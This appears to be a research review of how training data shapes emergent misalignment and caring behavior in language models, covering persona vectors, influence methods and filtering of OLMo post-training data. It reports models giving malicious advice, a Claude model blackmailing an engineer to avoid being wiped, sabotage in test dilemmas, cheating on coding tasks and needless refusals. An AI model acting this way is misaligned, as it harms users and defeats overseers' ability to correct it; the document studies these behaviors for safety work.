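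Shared wording can hardly explain this, because a Python function with a security hole has almost no words in common with praise for a dictator. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect without code, after training on bad advice about health, law, careers, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user needed money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice told them to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit bills. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect, so the model must have learned something from the replies being bad.

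The apparent intention behind the replies mattered too. In one version of the coding data, users said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on this version showed no emergent misalignment on the standard test.

### How much still depends on surface cues

Dubiński and colleagues found that one such model, GPT-4.1, still showed significant misalignment when the test prompts resembled its educational training data.

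Diluting the bad data had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful replies almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned under a system prompt to format them as a Python string. The researchers also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

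These models learned something abstract, since nothing in a poisoned recipe resembles malicious advice for a bored traveler, but when they used it depended on surface cues. The same could be true of kindness. An assistant might have a real concept of people's welfare but apply it mainly in conversations that look like its post-training examples. A user who mentions her father's death in a spreadsheet formula might then get no sympathy.

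### Persona features and concept directions

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study how fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They identified the features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, then tested them by adding their directions to the model's activations, which is called steering. Adding a feature they called the "toxic persona" made the original model behave maliciously, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. In pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

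Their explanation, which resembles the persona selection model, is that training on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character from pretraining, who also behaves badly in other ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes this explanation as contested, with other researchers attributing the broader bad behavior to the intention that the data imply or to properties of the training process.

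Researchers can also find a direction for a trait they have chosen in advance. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one method in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. The model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be evil and to be harmless. A second model, acting as a judge, discards replies that don't express the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of replies:

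v = average activation on evil replies − average activation on harmless replies

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted such vectors at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. But the vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. The study covered only evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, so it doesn't show when a direction for kindness appears.

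### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that tracing a single answer favors training examples that share its wording, even when the researcher wants to explain a broader trait. Their method, also called Concept Influence, traces the activation along a concept direction. It replaces g_q, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, with the gradient of that activation:

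concept influence ≈ (1/N) g_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_m, where g_v is the gradient of v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the model's activation at one layer on a test text x, and v is the concept direction. The score estimates how far one more copy of the training text would push the activation along v. The test text's wording still affects the score through g_v, but a training text can now score highly without making that wording more likely.

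In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and its reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime. This is only one reply, but it is better evidence that tracing a single answer picks up the answer's incidental subjects than that it matches words, because legal terms and tax relief are subjects, not shared phrases.

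Concept Influence takes as much computation as ordinary influence functions, so Kowal and colleagues derived cheaper versions in four steps:

1. Replace the curvature H with the identity matrix, which leaves g_v · g_m.
2. Use the chain rule to write this product as vᵀ M u. Here u is the gradient of the training text's log-probability with respect to the activations, and M describes how changing the parameters on one text affects the activations on the other. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves v · u.
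3. Approximate u by the difference between the activations on the training reply and on the reply the model would have written itself. This gives the projection difference, v · (a_training − a_own).
4. Leave out the model's own reply. This gives the vector filter, v · a_training.

On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 and Concept Influence took 1,170. The vector filter was about 20 times faster than Concept Influence, even before counting the time to calculate the curvature.

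The speed comes from discarding most of what makes the score an estimate of influence. The vector filter measures only how strongly a text expresses the concept, whether or not the model would learn anything from it. Here is an invented example with a direction for malice:

| Training reply | Activation on it | Activation on the model's own reply | Projection difference | Vector filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
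| Advice to skip insulin doses | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| A villain's speech that the user requested for a play | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The vector filter ranks the villain's speech first, although the model already writes such speeches and would change little by training on one more.

### Retraining without the top-ranked examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods by retraining the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and grade-school math problems with wrong solutions. Half of the examples in each dataset were benign. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, and fine-tuned the model again on the rest. A judge model then rated how evil or sycophantic the fine-tuned model's replies were.

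Concept Influence worked best for the evil trait in Qwen on all four datasets, but the best method varied in the other comparisons. The projection difference did best for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets, and the vector filter often did well with Llama. Ordinary influence functions generally did worse than the methods that used a concept direction. In a further test on human-written assistant conversations, the vector filter did best, and Concept Influence had no clear advantage over ordinary influence functions.

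The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math problems. A direction for evil probably detects little in a wrong sum, yet training on wrong sums can still make a model more evil. So how much a text expresses a trait doesn't reliably predict how much training on it strengthens that trait. Similarly, some texts that make an assistant kinder might not look kind.

Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1% to about 10%, according to a summary by Kowal and colleagues. This is less surprising given that half of the whole dataset was benign and the selected examples were presumably mostly bad. A random selection of bad examples would have been a fairer comparison.

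### Which bad examples matter most

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, with no good advice mixed in.

They also found a way to trace a broad behavior without choosing a concept direction. The misaligned model wrote ten replies to each test question, and a judge rated each one. The researchers then combined the gradients of the replies:

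g_behavior = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) gᵢ

Here sᵢ is the misalignment rating of reply i, s̄ is the average rating for that question, and gᵢ is the gradient of the reply's log-probability. Anything that makes all ten replies more likely, such as writing in English or giving advice, largely cancels out. Dai and colleagues used this contrast for pairs of sentences, and the method extends it to open-ended replies.

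The table shows the effect of removing a fifth of the career advice and retraining. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Models trained on only 5% of the data had misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples the researchers selected. The researchers also sorted the examples into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately. Misalignment rose with influence across the whole range, though not at every step. This is some of the best evidence that influence scores can predict how a broad trait spreads. Each condition had 12 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

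On an equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and EK-FAC made more mistakes. Yet removing examples by their EK-FAC scores changed the model at least as much as removing them by WildGuard's. This supports the earlier objection to the planted-example tests, that sorting examples into the right category is different from finding the ones that affect behavior.

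Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples matter more. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting examples by these qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence. Some examples may matter more partly because the model learns more from them overall. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad advice less often on the training subject itself, slightly under 80% of the time compared with about 95%.

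The most influential examples also differed between models. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two subjects some correlations were negative. Repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. If every model learned malice through the same concept in the same way, we would expect their rankings to be more similar. The models may still share the concept but learn different things from each example because their prior knowledge differs.

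Similarity between prompts may also affect how far the behavior spreads. The conference paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared a model's activations on training and test prompts, without the replies, before fine-tuning. It reports that the degree of overlap between these activations could explain detailed differences in alignment scores after fine-tuning. That fits the fish recipes, where a prompt about the sea was enough to bring out the trait.

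### Web pages that activate the harmful features

If fine-tuning strengthens features that already exist, those features must come from earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the pretraining text these features came from. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers then compared each model's features with those of a model trained on good advice from the same field.

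Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusals, responses to a crisis and empathetic language. Steering with a single jailbreak feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of the harmful fine-tuning produced. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

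Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, sarcastic opinion pieces, and first-person accounts of abuse. A victim's account can evidently activate the same feature as a villain's boast, much as warnings about dangerous AI influenced the 2023 assistant's plans for gaining power.

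The researchers next fine-tuned models on this material. They first turned the human-written pages into replies with as little editing as possible. Models trained on these replies gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and replies based on the same pages. Trained on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time and remained mostly coherent. With new questions and replies based on random pages, the rate was 4.0% under the same settings. The content of the pages therefore mattered, but only in a suitable form. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the style of AI-written text made the difference.

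This is weaker evidence than a retraining test on pretraining data would give. A page that activates a feature may not have helped create it, and the researchers had to use pages from another model's corpus because the models' own pretraining data are not public. The early formation that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found also adds to the concern that influence functions miss the texts that first gave rise to a concept.

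### Whether kindness spreads in the same way

If harmful behavior can spread through shared features, good behavior may too. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they repaired a misaligned GPT-4o. Training it on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But GPT-4o was well behaved before the harmful training, so the good examples may just have restored its earlier behavior.

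*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models on data that differed by only 5%. For that 5%, one model got standard data, and the other got health conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and concern for human welfare. The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11 percentage points. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. In another experiment, training a model on beneficial traits without health or science data improved its answers about health and mental health.

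Shared wording does not easily explain why training on health advice improved honesty in coding. But the traits include much besides kindness, and a general habit of being careful and admitting limits could account for many of the gains. The comparison also changed both the conversations and the reward, so health conversations with an ordinary reward would have been a better control.

Refusals spread as well. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a version of Mistral-7B that had no safety training and trained it to handle requests involving either harassment or illegal acts. The resulting models became safer in general, including on kinds of harmful request that had been filtered out of the training data. They could have learned a broad habit of refusing without any concern for the people at risk. But they also endorsed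 statements that fit the ethical theory behind their training examples, which suggests they learned more than how to refuse.

In the study most relevant to caring answers, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about animal welfare that never mentioned humans. The model became more compassionate toward humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further training on ordinary instructions. If the result holds up, it is the kind of spread a general concept of welfare would produce.

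There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The test of human compassion had only 15 questions, and the study did not correct for the many comparisons it made. The documents also deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings". A model could score well by using this vocabulary about people too, which would be closer to surface matching. The effect on animal questions weakened with further training. The model trained on documents initially scored 77%, compared with 40% for the model trained on example conversations, but after 5,000 unrelated training examples both scored about 52%. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) similarly found that ordinary helpfulness training can damage compassion learned earlier.

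Kindness may also have a more complicated internal structure than malice. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched three open models for activation directions behind three parts of a supportive reply: acknowledging feelings, showing an understanding of the situation and asking questions. The direction for understanding pointed partly away from the other two, and steering a model to ask more questions made it acknowledge feelings less. Giving the models different personas changed their empathy scores a lot, but the three directions accounted for only about 3% of the change in activations.

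These directions describe ways of expressing empathy, so a single concept of welfare could still underlie them. They may also be partly superficial, because Ha and colleagues measured activations at the end of each reply, where the direction for asking questions could partly reflect a question mark. Still, a researcher who uses one direction to trace "kindness" could easily be tracing only one part of it.

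### Choosing the concept in advance

Concept Influence is hard to use as evidence on whether caring answers reflect abstract values, because the researcher chooses the abstract concept beforehand. If the researcher supplies a direction for welfare, the method ranks training texts by how far they move the model along it. The top texts will look thematic and morally relevant even if the direction has little to do with how the model answers a bereaved user.

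The missing step is the link from the direction to the answer. For small changes:

influence on the answer ≈ (influence on v's activation × effect of that activation on the answer) + influence by other routes

Suppose that a story about an engineer who delays opening an unsafe bridge raises the activation along a welfare direction by 0.2, and its total influence on a condolence is 0.12. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the condolence's log-probability, the direction accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12, and the model is probably using the concept. If each unit adds only 0.05, the direction accounts for 0.01, and nearly all of the influence comes by other routes, perhaps through shared phrases. The story's concept influence is 0.2 in both cases. (These numbers are invented.)

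For evil, much of the evidence for this link comes from steering and retraining. Adding the direction makes models behave maliciously, and removing the examples that score highly on it makes the retrained model less evil. Kowal and colleagues tested only evil and sycophancy, so their results don't show whether the link holds for kindness. A direction that changes behavior also might not be the only one that matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that penalizing a trait along its known direction failed in earlier work, because training produced the same trait through other directions.

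The label on a direction can also be wrong. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, built an empathy direction by contrasting replies that put people's wellbeing first with replies that put a task first. In one small model, the direction separated the two kinds of reply perfectly, even after Cadile removed 41 empathy-related words from the test texts. But on another set of replies, every score was negative, and the empathetic replies were only less negative than the rest. Cadile suggests that the direction may measure a lack of focus on the task. If so, the training texts that rank highly for it might include both a kind nurse's diary and a rambling account of a holiday.

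A direction for kindness would be more convincing if the researcher built it from replies in which warmth and good advice varied independently, as in the proposed correlation test. Steering along it should then change the model's advice about a dog in a hot car, a case that shares neither wording nor subject with those replies. Tracing judged replies, as Paulo and colleagues did, wouldn't require choosing a direction, but the judge would still need a definition of kindness that doesn't reward a sympathetic tone.

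## Removing suspect examples from the post-training of OLMo models

The training data of real assistants may contain bad examples, even though developers don't plant them. Outsiders can look for such examples in the post-training data of OLMo, a family of open models, because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes that data and intermediate versions of each model. Leon Bergen, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, told Ai2 (2026) that this access let his team change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official models.

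In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to predict example replies word by word, so it picks up their formatting and tone along with their content. Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually comes next. Each prompt now has an accepted reply and a rejected one, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(accepted) / p₀(accepted) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is a reply's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability before DPO, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the accepted reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, so features the two replies share largely cancel out.

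### A word limit that undid refusals

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused this request all 100 times, but when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", 95% of its replies were harmful. Across 120 requests of this form from real conversations, harmful replies rose sharply from SFT to DPO. The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

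A word limit does not affect whether a false message would hurt someone, so the model's refusals after DPO depended partly on the format of the request.

To find the preference pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri applied a form of representation similarity to differences between replies:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused after SFT but sometimes carried out after DPO, and only when a formatting instruction was present.
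2. For each request, they ran both models' replies through the SFT model and subtracted its average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful reply. The average of these differences is the behavior vector b.
3. For each training pair i, they subtracted the average activations on the rejected reply from those on the accepted reply, which gives dᵢ.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity b · dᵢ / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖).

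Adding b to the SFT model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but again only when they included a formatting instruction.

The five top-ranked pairs involved crude comedy, sexual stories and a poem mocking a public figure's looks. They had little in common with a smear against a competitor, except that the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply was the one that refused, in one case to a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. The accepted reply in each pair was the one GPT-4o had graded highest, so the data was inconsistent about when to refuse.

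Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels of the top 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four models, out of the 20 that wrote the data | 84% |

Removing pairs did not noticeably hurt math or instruction following, but swapping labels slightly lowered math scores. The 84% figure is harder to interpret because, if the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove more than a third of the pairs. Part of the gain may therefore come from doing less preference training.

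Two other rankings reduced the behavior less when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, though both reduced it more at the smallest removal size. One used GPT-5-mini to judge how toxic each reply was, and the other used LESS, a gradient-based method. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests. That search started from 8,000 candidates and used about 3.2 million replies, with 100 per candidate from each model both with and without the formatting instruction. The researchers also used a limited version of the gradient method, with LoRA on only 5% of the pairs.

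Still, the retraining results partly address the objection that representation similarity finds examples that look like a behavior without causing it, since removing the pairs it found changed the model's behavior.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such effects before training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to post-train OLMo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder to measure which features were more active on accepted replies than on rejected ones. These differences predicted how the features in the model's own replies would change after DPO, with an R² of 0.9. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² of 0.58).

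DPO on Dolci also weakened refusals, partly because some accepted replies complied with harmful requests presented as fiction. According to Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, training on a corrected dataset restored the refusals and kept most of the performance gains.

Removing suspect examples only partly eliminated other behaviors. After DPO, the model gave many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and almost all of them were invented. This is worrying because a reply to a frightened user may look more caring with five links to support services, and a grader who doesn't click on them might well prefer it.

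### Behaviors that survived the removal of examples

Rosser and Lee expected filtering to work on SFT data too. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), they describe how it mostly failed. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a 1% sample of its SFT data, about 25,000 examples, and studied seven behaviors:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
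- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning toward liberal answers
- leaning toward answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every example for each behavior with several methods: EK-FAC, a language model that read the examples, a classifier trained on activations (a probe), and activation differences adapted from Goodfire's work. They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. Targeted removal reduced refusals more than random removal did. For the other behaviors, it was generally no better than random removal, and sometimes worse. Removing the examples selected by a probe seemed to make the model cite ethical frameworks less, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant.

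The result about feelings is the most relevant to caring answers. Only 50 of the examples, about 0.2%, contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

It is unclear how many of those 50 examples each method removed. The language-model judge had instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance, so it might give a low score to a reply that simply tells a grieving user that her feelings are valid. Deleting the 300 or so examples that contain the word "feeling" would have been a simpler test.

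To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign ones. Training on this mix produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of removal | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
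| Activation differences | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

Most of the methods clearly worked here, but EK-FAC barely beat random removal, even though it left fewer risky examples than activation differences did. In the bad-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues, however, EK-FAC scores predicted which examples spread misalignment. Their queries contrasted better and worse replies to the same question, which may explain some of the difference.

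But the control removed half of the data, which was exactly enough to eliminate every bad example. The main experiments removed at most a quarter, and the number of responsible examples was unknown. The control shows that the methods can recognize a distinct kind of bad example, but not that removing 10% of a dataset is enough to change a behavior that many kinds of example encourage.

Two further experiments suggest that the behaviors did not depend on a few obvious examples. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, nearly all of the behaviors still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent and refusals did not increase. In the other experiment, they removed the bold markers from training examples, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

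### Objections to the filtering study

One reader disputed the bold-text result in the comments. The original experiment had changed only the coding data, but in the reader's quick replication, stripping bold from the right examples helped. The reader also found that the model used bold text in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study, so fine-tuning had less of an effect to remove. The reader cautioned that the replication might differ in subtle ways, such as its questions.

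Between pretraining and post-training, OLMo 3 goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. Kyle O'Brien, who is building the safety lab Geodesic Research, said much of this material seemed to him to resemble the later SFT data. Rosser and Lee note that it includes Tulu 3, an earlier post-training dataset that Ai2 reused in Dolci. The model could therefore already have been trained on replies similar to those removed from the fine-tuning sample, or even on copies of them.

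Another reader suggested that the cues for a persona are spread across nearly all of the text in ways that people can't recognize. The reader compared this to an experiment in which a model picked up a preference for Catholicism even after researchers removed every example that seemed likely to cause it. One of the filtering researchers suspected instead that each remaining example slightly favored Catholicism and that an expert would notice. Similar doubts apply to filtering in general. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) studied traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, and found that attribution did not reliably filter them out. Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples.

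Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 98% for the official version of OLMo 3. With so many unusable answers, a modest effect of filtering could be hard to detect.

### Why the two results differ

The share of data removed does not explain the difference, since Xiao and Aranguri removed 8% of their pairs and Rosser and Lee removed at least 10% of their examples.

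The type of training probably explains part of why removing examples works better for some behaviors than others. When a preference pair differs mainly in whether the reply refuses, removing it removes a clear signal about refusing. An SFT example about a broken printer, by contrast, can teach politeness, bold text and a habit of presenting both sides at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues brought bold text learned in DPO back to roughly its SFT level, mainly by filtering tokens or correcting the reward, but this only undid what DPO had added. The training stage can't be the whole explanation, because refusals could be removed in SFT while invented links were hard to remove from DPO.

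Whether unrelated examples produce a behavior predicts how hard it is to remove better than the behavior's breadth does. Refusing harmful requests and saying "your feelings are valid" are both fairly specific, but the second was much harder to remove. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusals, and adding back the examples that scored highest for refusal restored them. The other behaviors all appeared to some extent after training on code.

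Redundancy could explain why removing examples has no effect even when the examples taught the behavior. Suppose that n examples encourage a habit, and the model shows it with probability

P(n) = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−n/500))

With 600 such examples, the model shows the habit 63% of the time, and removing 500 of them lowers this to 16%. With 5,000, it shows the habit 90% of the time, and removing 500 makes no visible difference. As with the memorized quotations in the 2023 study, each example would also have a very low influence score. Yet without any of the 5,000, the habit would disappear. (These numbers are invented.)

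The emergent-misalignment control is consistent with this. Random removal eliminated half of the risky examples, but three-quarters of the misalignment remained. Another test is also consistent. Rosser and Lee removed more and more examples of presenting both sides, and the behavior declined at about the same rate whether they used the judge's ranking or removed examples at random.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the remaining examples can still teach a behavior after the suspect ones are removed. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. The model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when trained on replies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on OLMo's original replies. Replacing Gemini's replies with OLMo's on only the 734 prompts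 where a reply mentioned a date removed the confusion, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test, using 540 prompts that involved role-play.

The new replies may have taught the model the opposite lesson, as may the rewritten replies that Luo and colleagues tested and the label swap in OLMo 2. The comparison therefore shows that dates were an effective place to correct the model, and that other replies could sustain the confusion without them. Google DeepMind similarly concludes that estimating the effect of removing a few examples makes sense when a behavior depends on those examples, but is poorly suited to cases where any large enough part of the data would produce it.

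The other possibility is that fine-tuning mostly brought out dispositions the model already had. Rosser and Lee tested this by cutting off the official assistant's answers just before a behavior appeared and letting the midtrained model continue. For most behaviors, it continued in much the same way. They concluded that SFT had mainly made the model act as an assistant more consistently, but that it had learned to refuse and to validate feelings during SFT.

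They also repeated part of the experiment on a model that had not gone through midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings at the 10% level. This supports the idea that midtraining had made the behavior harder to remove by filtering. The result doesn't rule out redundancy, because the training was also four times longer and the model still needed to learn how to be an assistant.

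The evidence favors existing dispositions as the main explanation for the models' political lean and their tendency to cite ethical frameworks and present both sides. For validating feelings, it points to a mixture of earlier training and redundant examples, with poor detection as a possible third cause. Nobody has yet compared SFT and DPO by tracing the same behavior through both stages with the same model and methods. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

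### What one refusal example teaches

A single example can also teach several lessons at once, which makes the effect of removing it hard to predict. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to separate these lessons. They first built a simple model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses, using 75 features from a sparse autoencoder:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

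X contains each feature's activity on thousands of prompts, and Y is the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". Each entry of W measures how strongly a feature predicts refusal, and the constant λ keeps these weights small. Habibi and colleagues call W a symbolic policy. For each of 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful replies to harmless ones, they took one training step on the example, measured the changes in X and Y, and calculated the resulting change in W.

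One example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, but it also strengthened refusal's links with fraud and with stereotypes about religious groups. Of the ten features it affected most unusually, the one whose weight changed most was about trivia and everyday productivity questions. The model may have learned more from this example about refusing in general than about violence.

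Habibi and colleagues then removed examples that seemed to act mainly on the wrong features. When people reviewed the flagged examples, accuracy on 200 test prompts was 84.0%, compared with 79.5% after training on all 200 examples. Automatic removal reached 80.0%. But the 4.5-point gain is only nine prompts, they did not compare it with random removal, and the original model scored 85.0% without any of this training. W is also a crude summary. On one set of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The method is more useful for finding examples to inspect than for explaining why a model refuses.

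Luo and colleagues saw a similar spread after retraining. When they rewrote the most influential replies as refusals, OLMo2-7B became safer on several tests of harmful requests, but its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, fell from 52% to 25%. Concern for users' welfare would be a reason to help with those harmless requests. Refusals may be the easiest caring answers to trace and remove partly because a model can learn them as a general habit of refusing.

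### What a null result means for caring answers

Suppose researchers removed the 2,500 fine-tuning examples that an attribution method scored highest for sympathy toward bereaved users, and the retrained assistant still wrote "I'm so sorry about your father." Three explanations would fit this null result. The other 22,500 examples might teach the same response, since a patient reply to a confused programmer can also show consideration for the user. The model might have learned to respond this way before post-training. Or the attribution method might have picked the wrong examples.

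The fact that a value survives the removal is also not evidence that it is abstract. The stock phrase "Your feelings are valid" survived the removal of 2,500 examples. A model can learn a habit of wording, just as it can learn a concept of welfare, from the examples that remain, and it can learn either before fine-tuning begins.

Researchers could test some of these explanations. To find out whether the disposition was already there, they could fine-tune the model only on code and then send it the bereaved user's request. To test for redundancy, they could start from a model that had not gone through midtraining, remove sympathetic replies in increasing amounts, and see whether the behavior collapses at some point. Neither test would show whether the model had learned a phrase or a concept. Testing that would require requests where the kind reply differs from the pleasing one. For example,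 an assistant that had learned only the phrase might tell the man who has stopped taking his heart medication that his feelings are valid.

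## Training on ethical reasons and training on the test cases

Removing examples often leaves a behavior in place, so researchers have also added training data about values and measured what changed. This shows the actual effect of a whole dataset rather than an estimate of one text's effect.

### Similar dilemmas and advice to users

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. It can blackmail him or accept the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

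The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test. The score is the model's average rate of misbehavior across three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues generated dilemmas similar to the test cases, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts they kept, in which the assistant behaved well, barely helped. They then generated new replies under an extra instruction, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. In these replies, the assistant tended to reason about its values instead of just ignoring the unethical option, and training on them worked much better.

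In another dataset, called "difficult advice", the user faced the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why people with more knowledge of the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Finally, to complete the dataset, Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the reply.

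| Added training data | Misbehavior in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also reasons about ethics (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewriting (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

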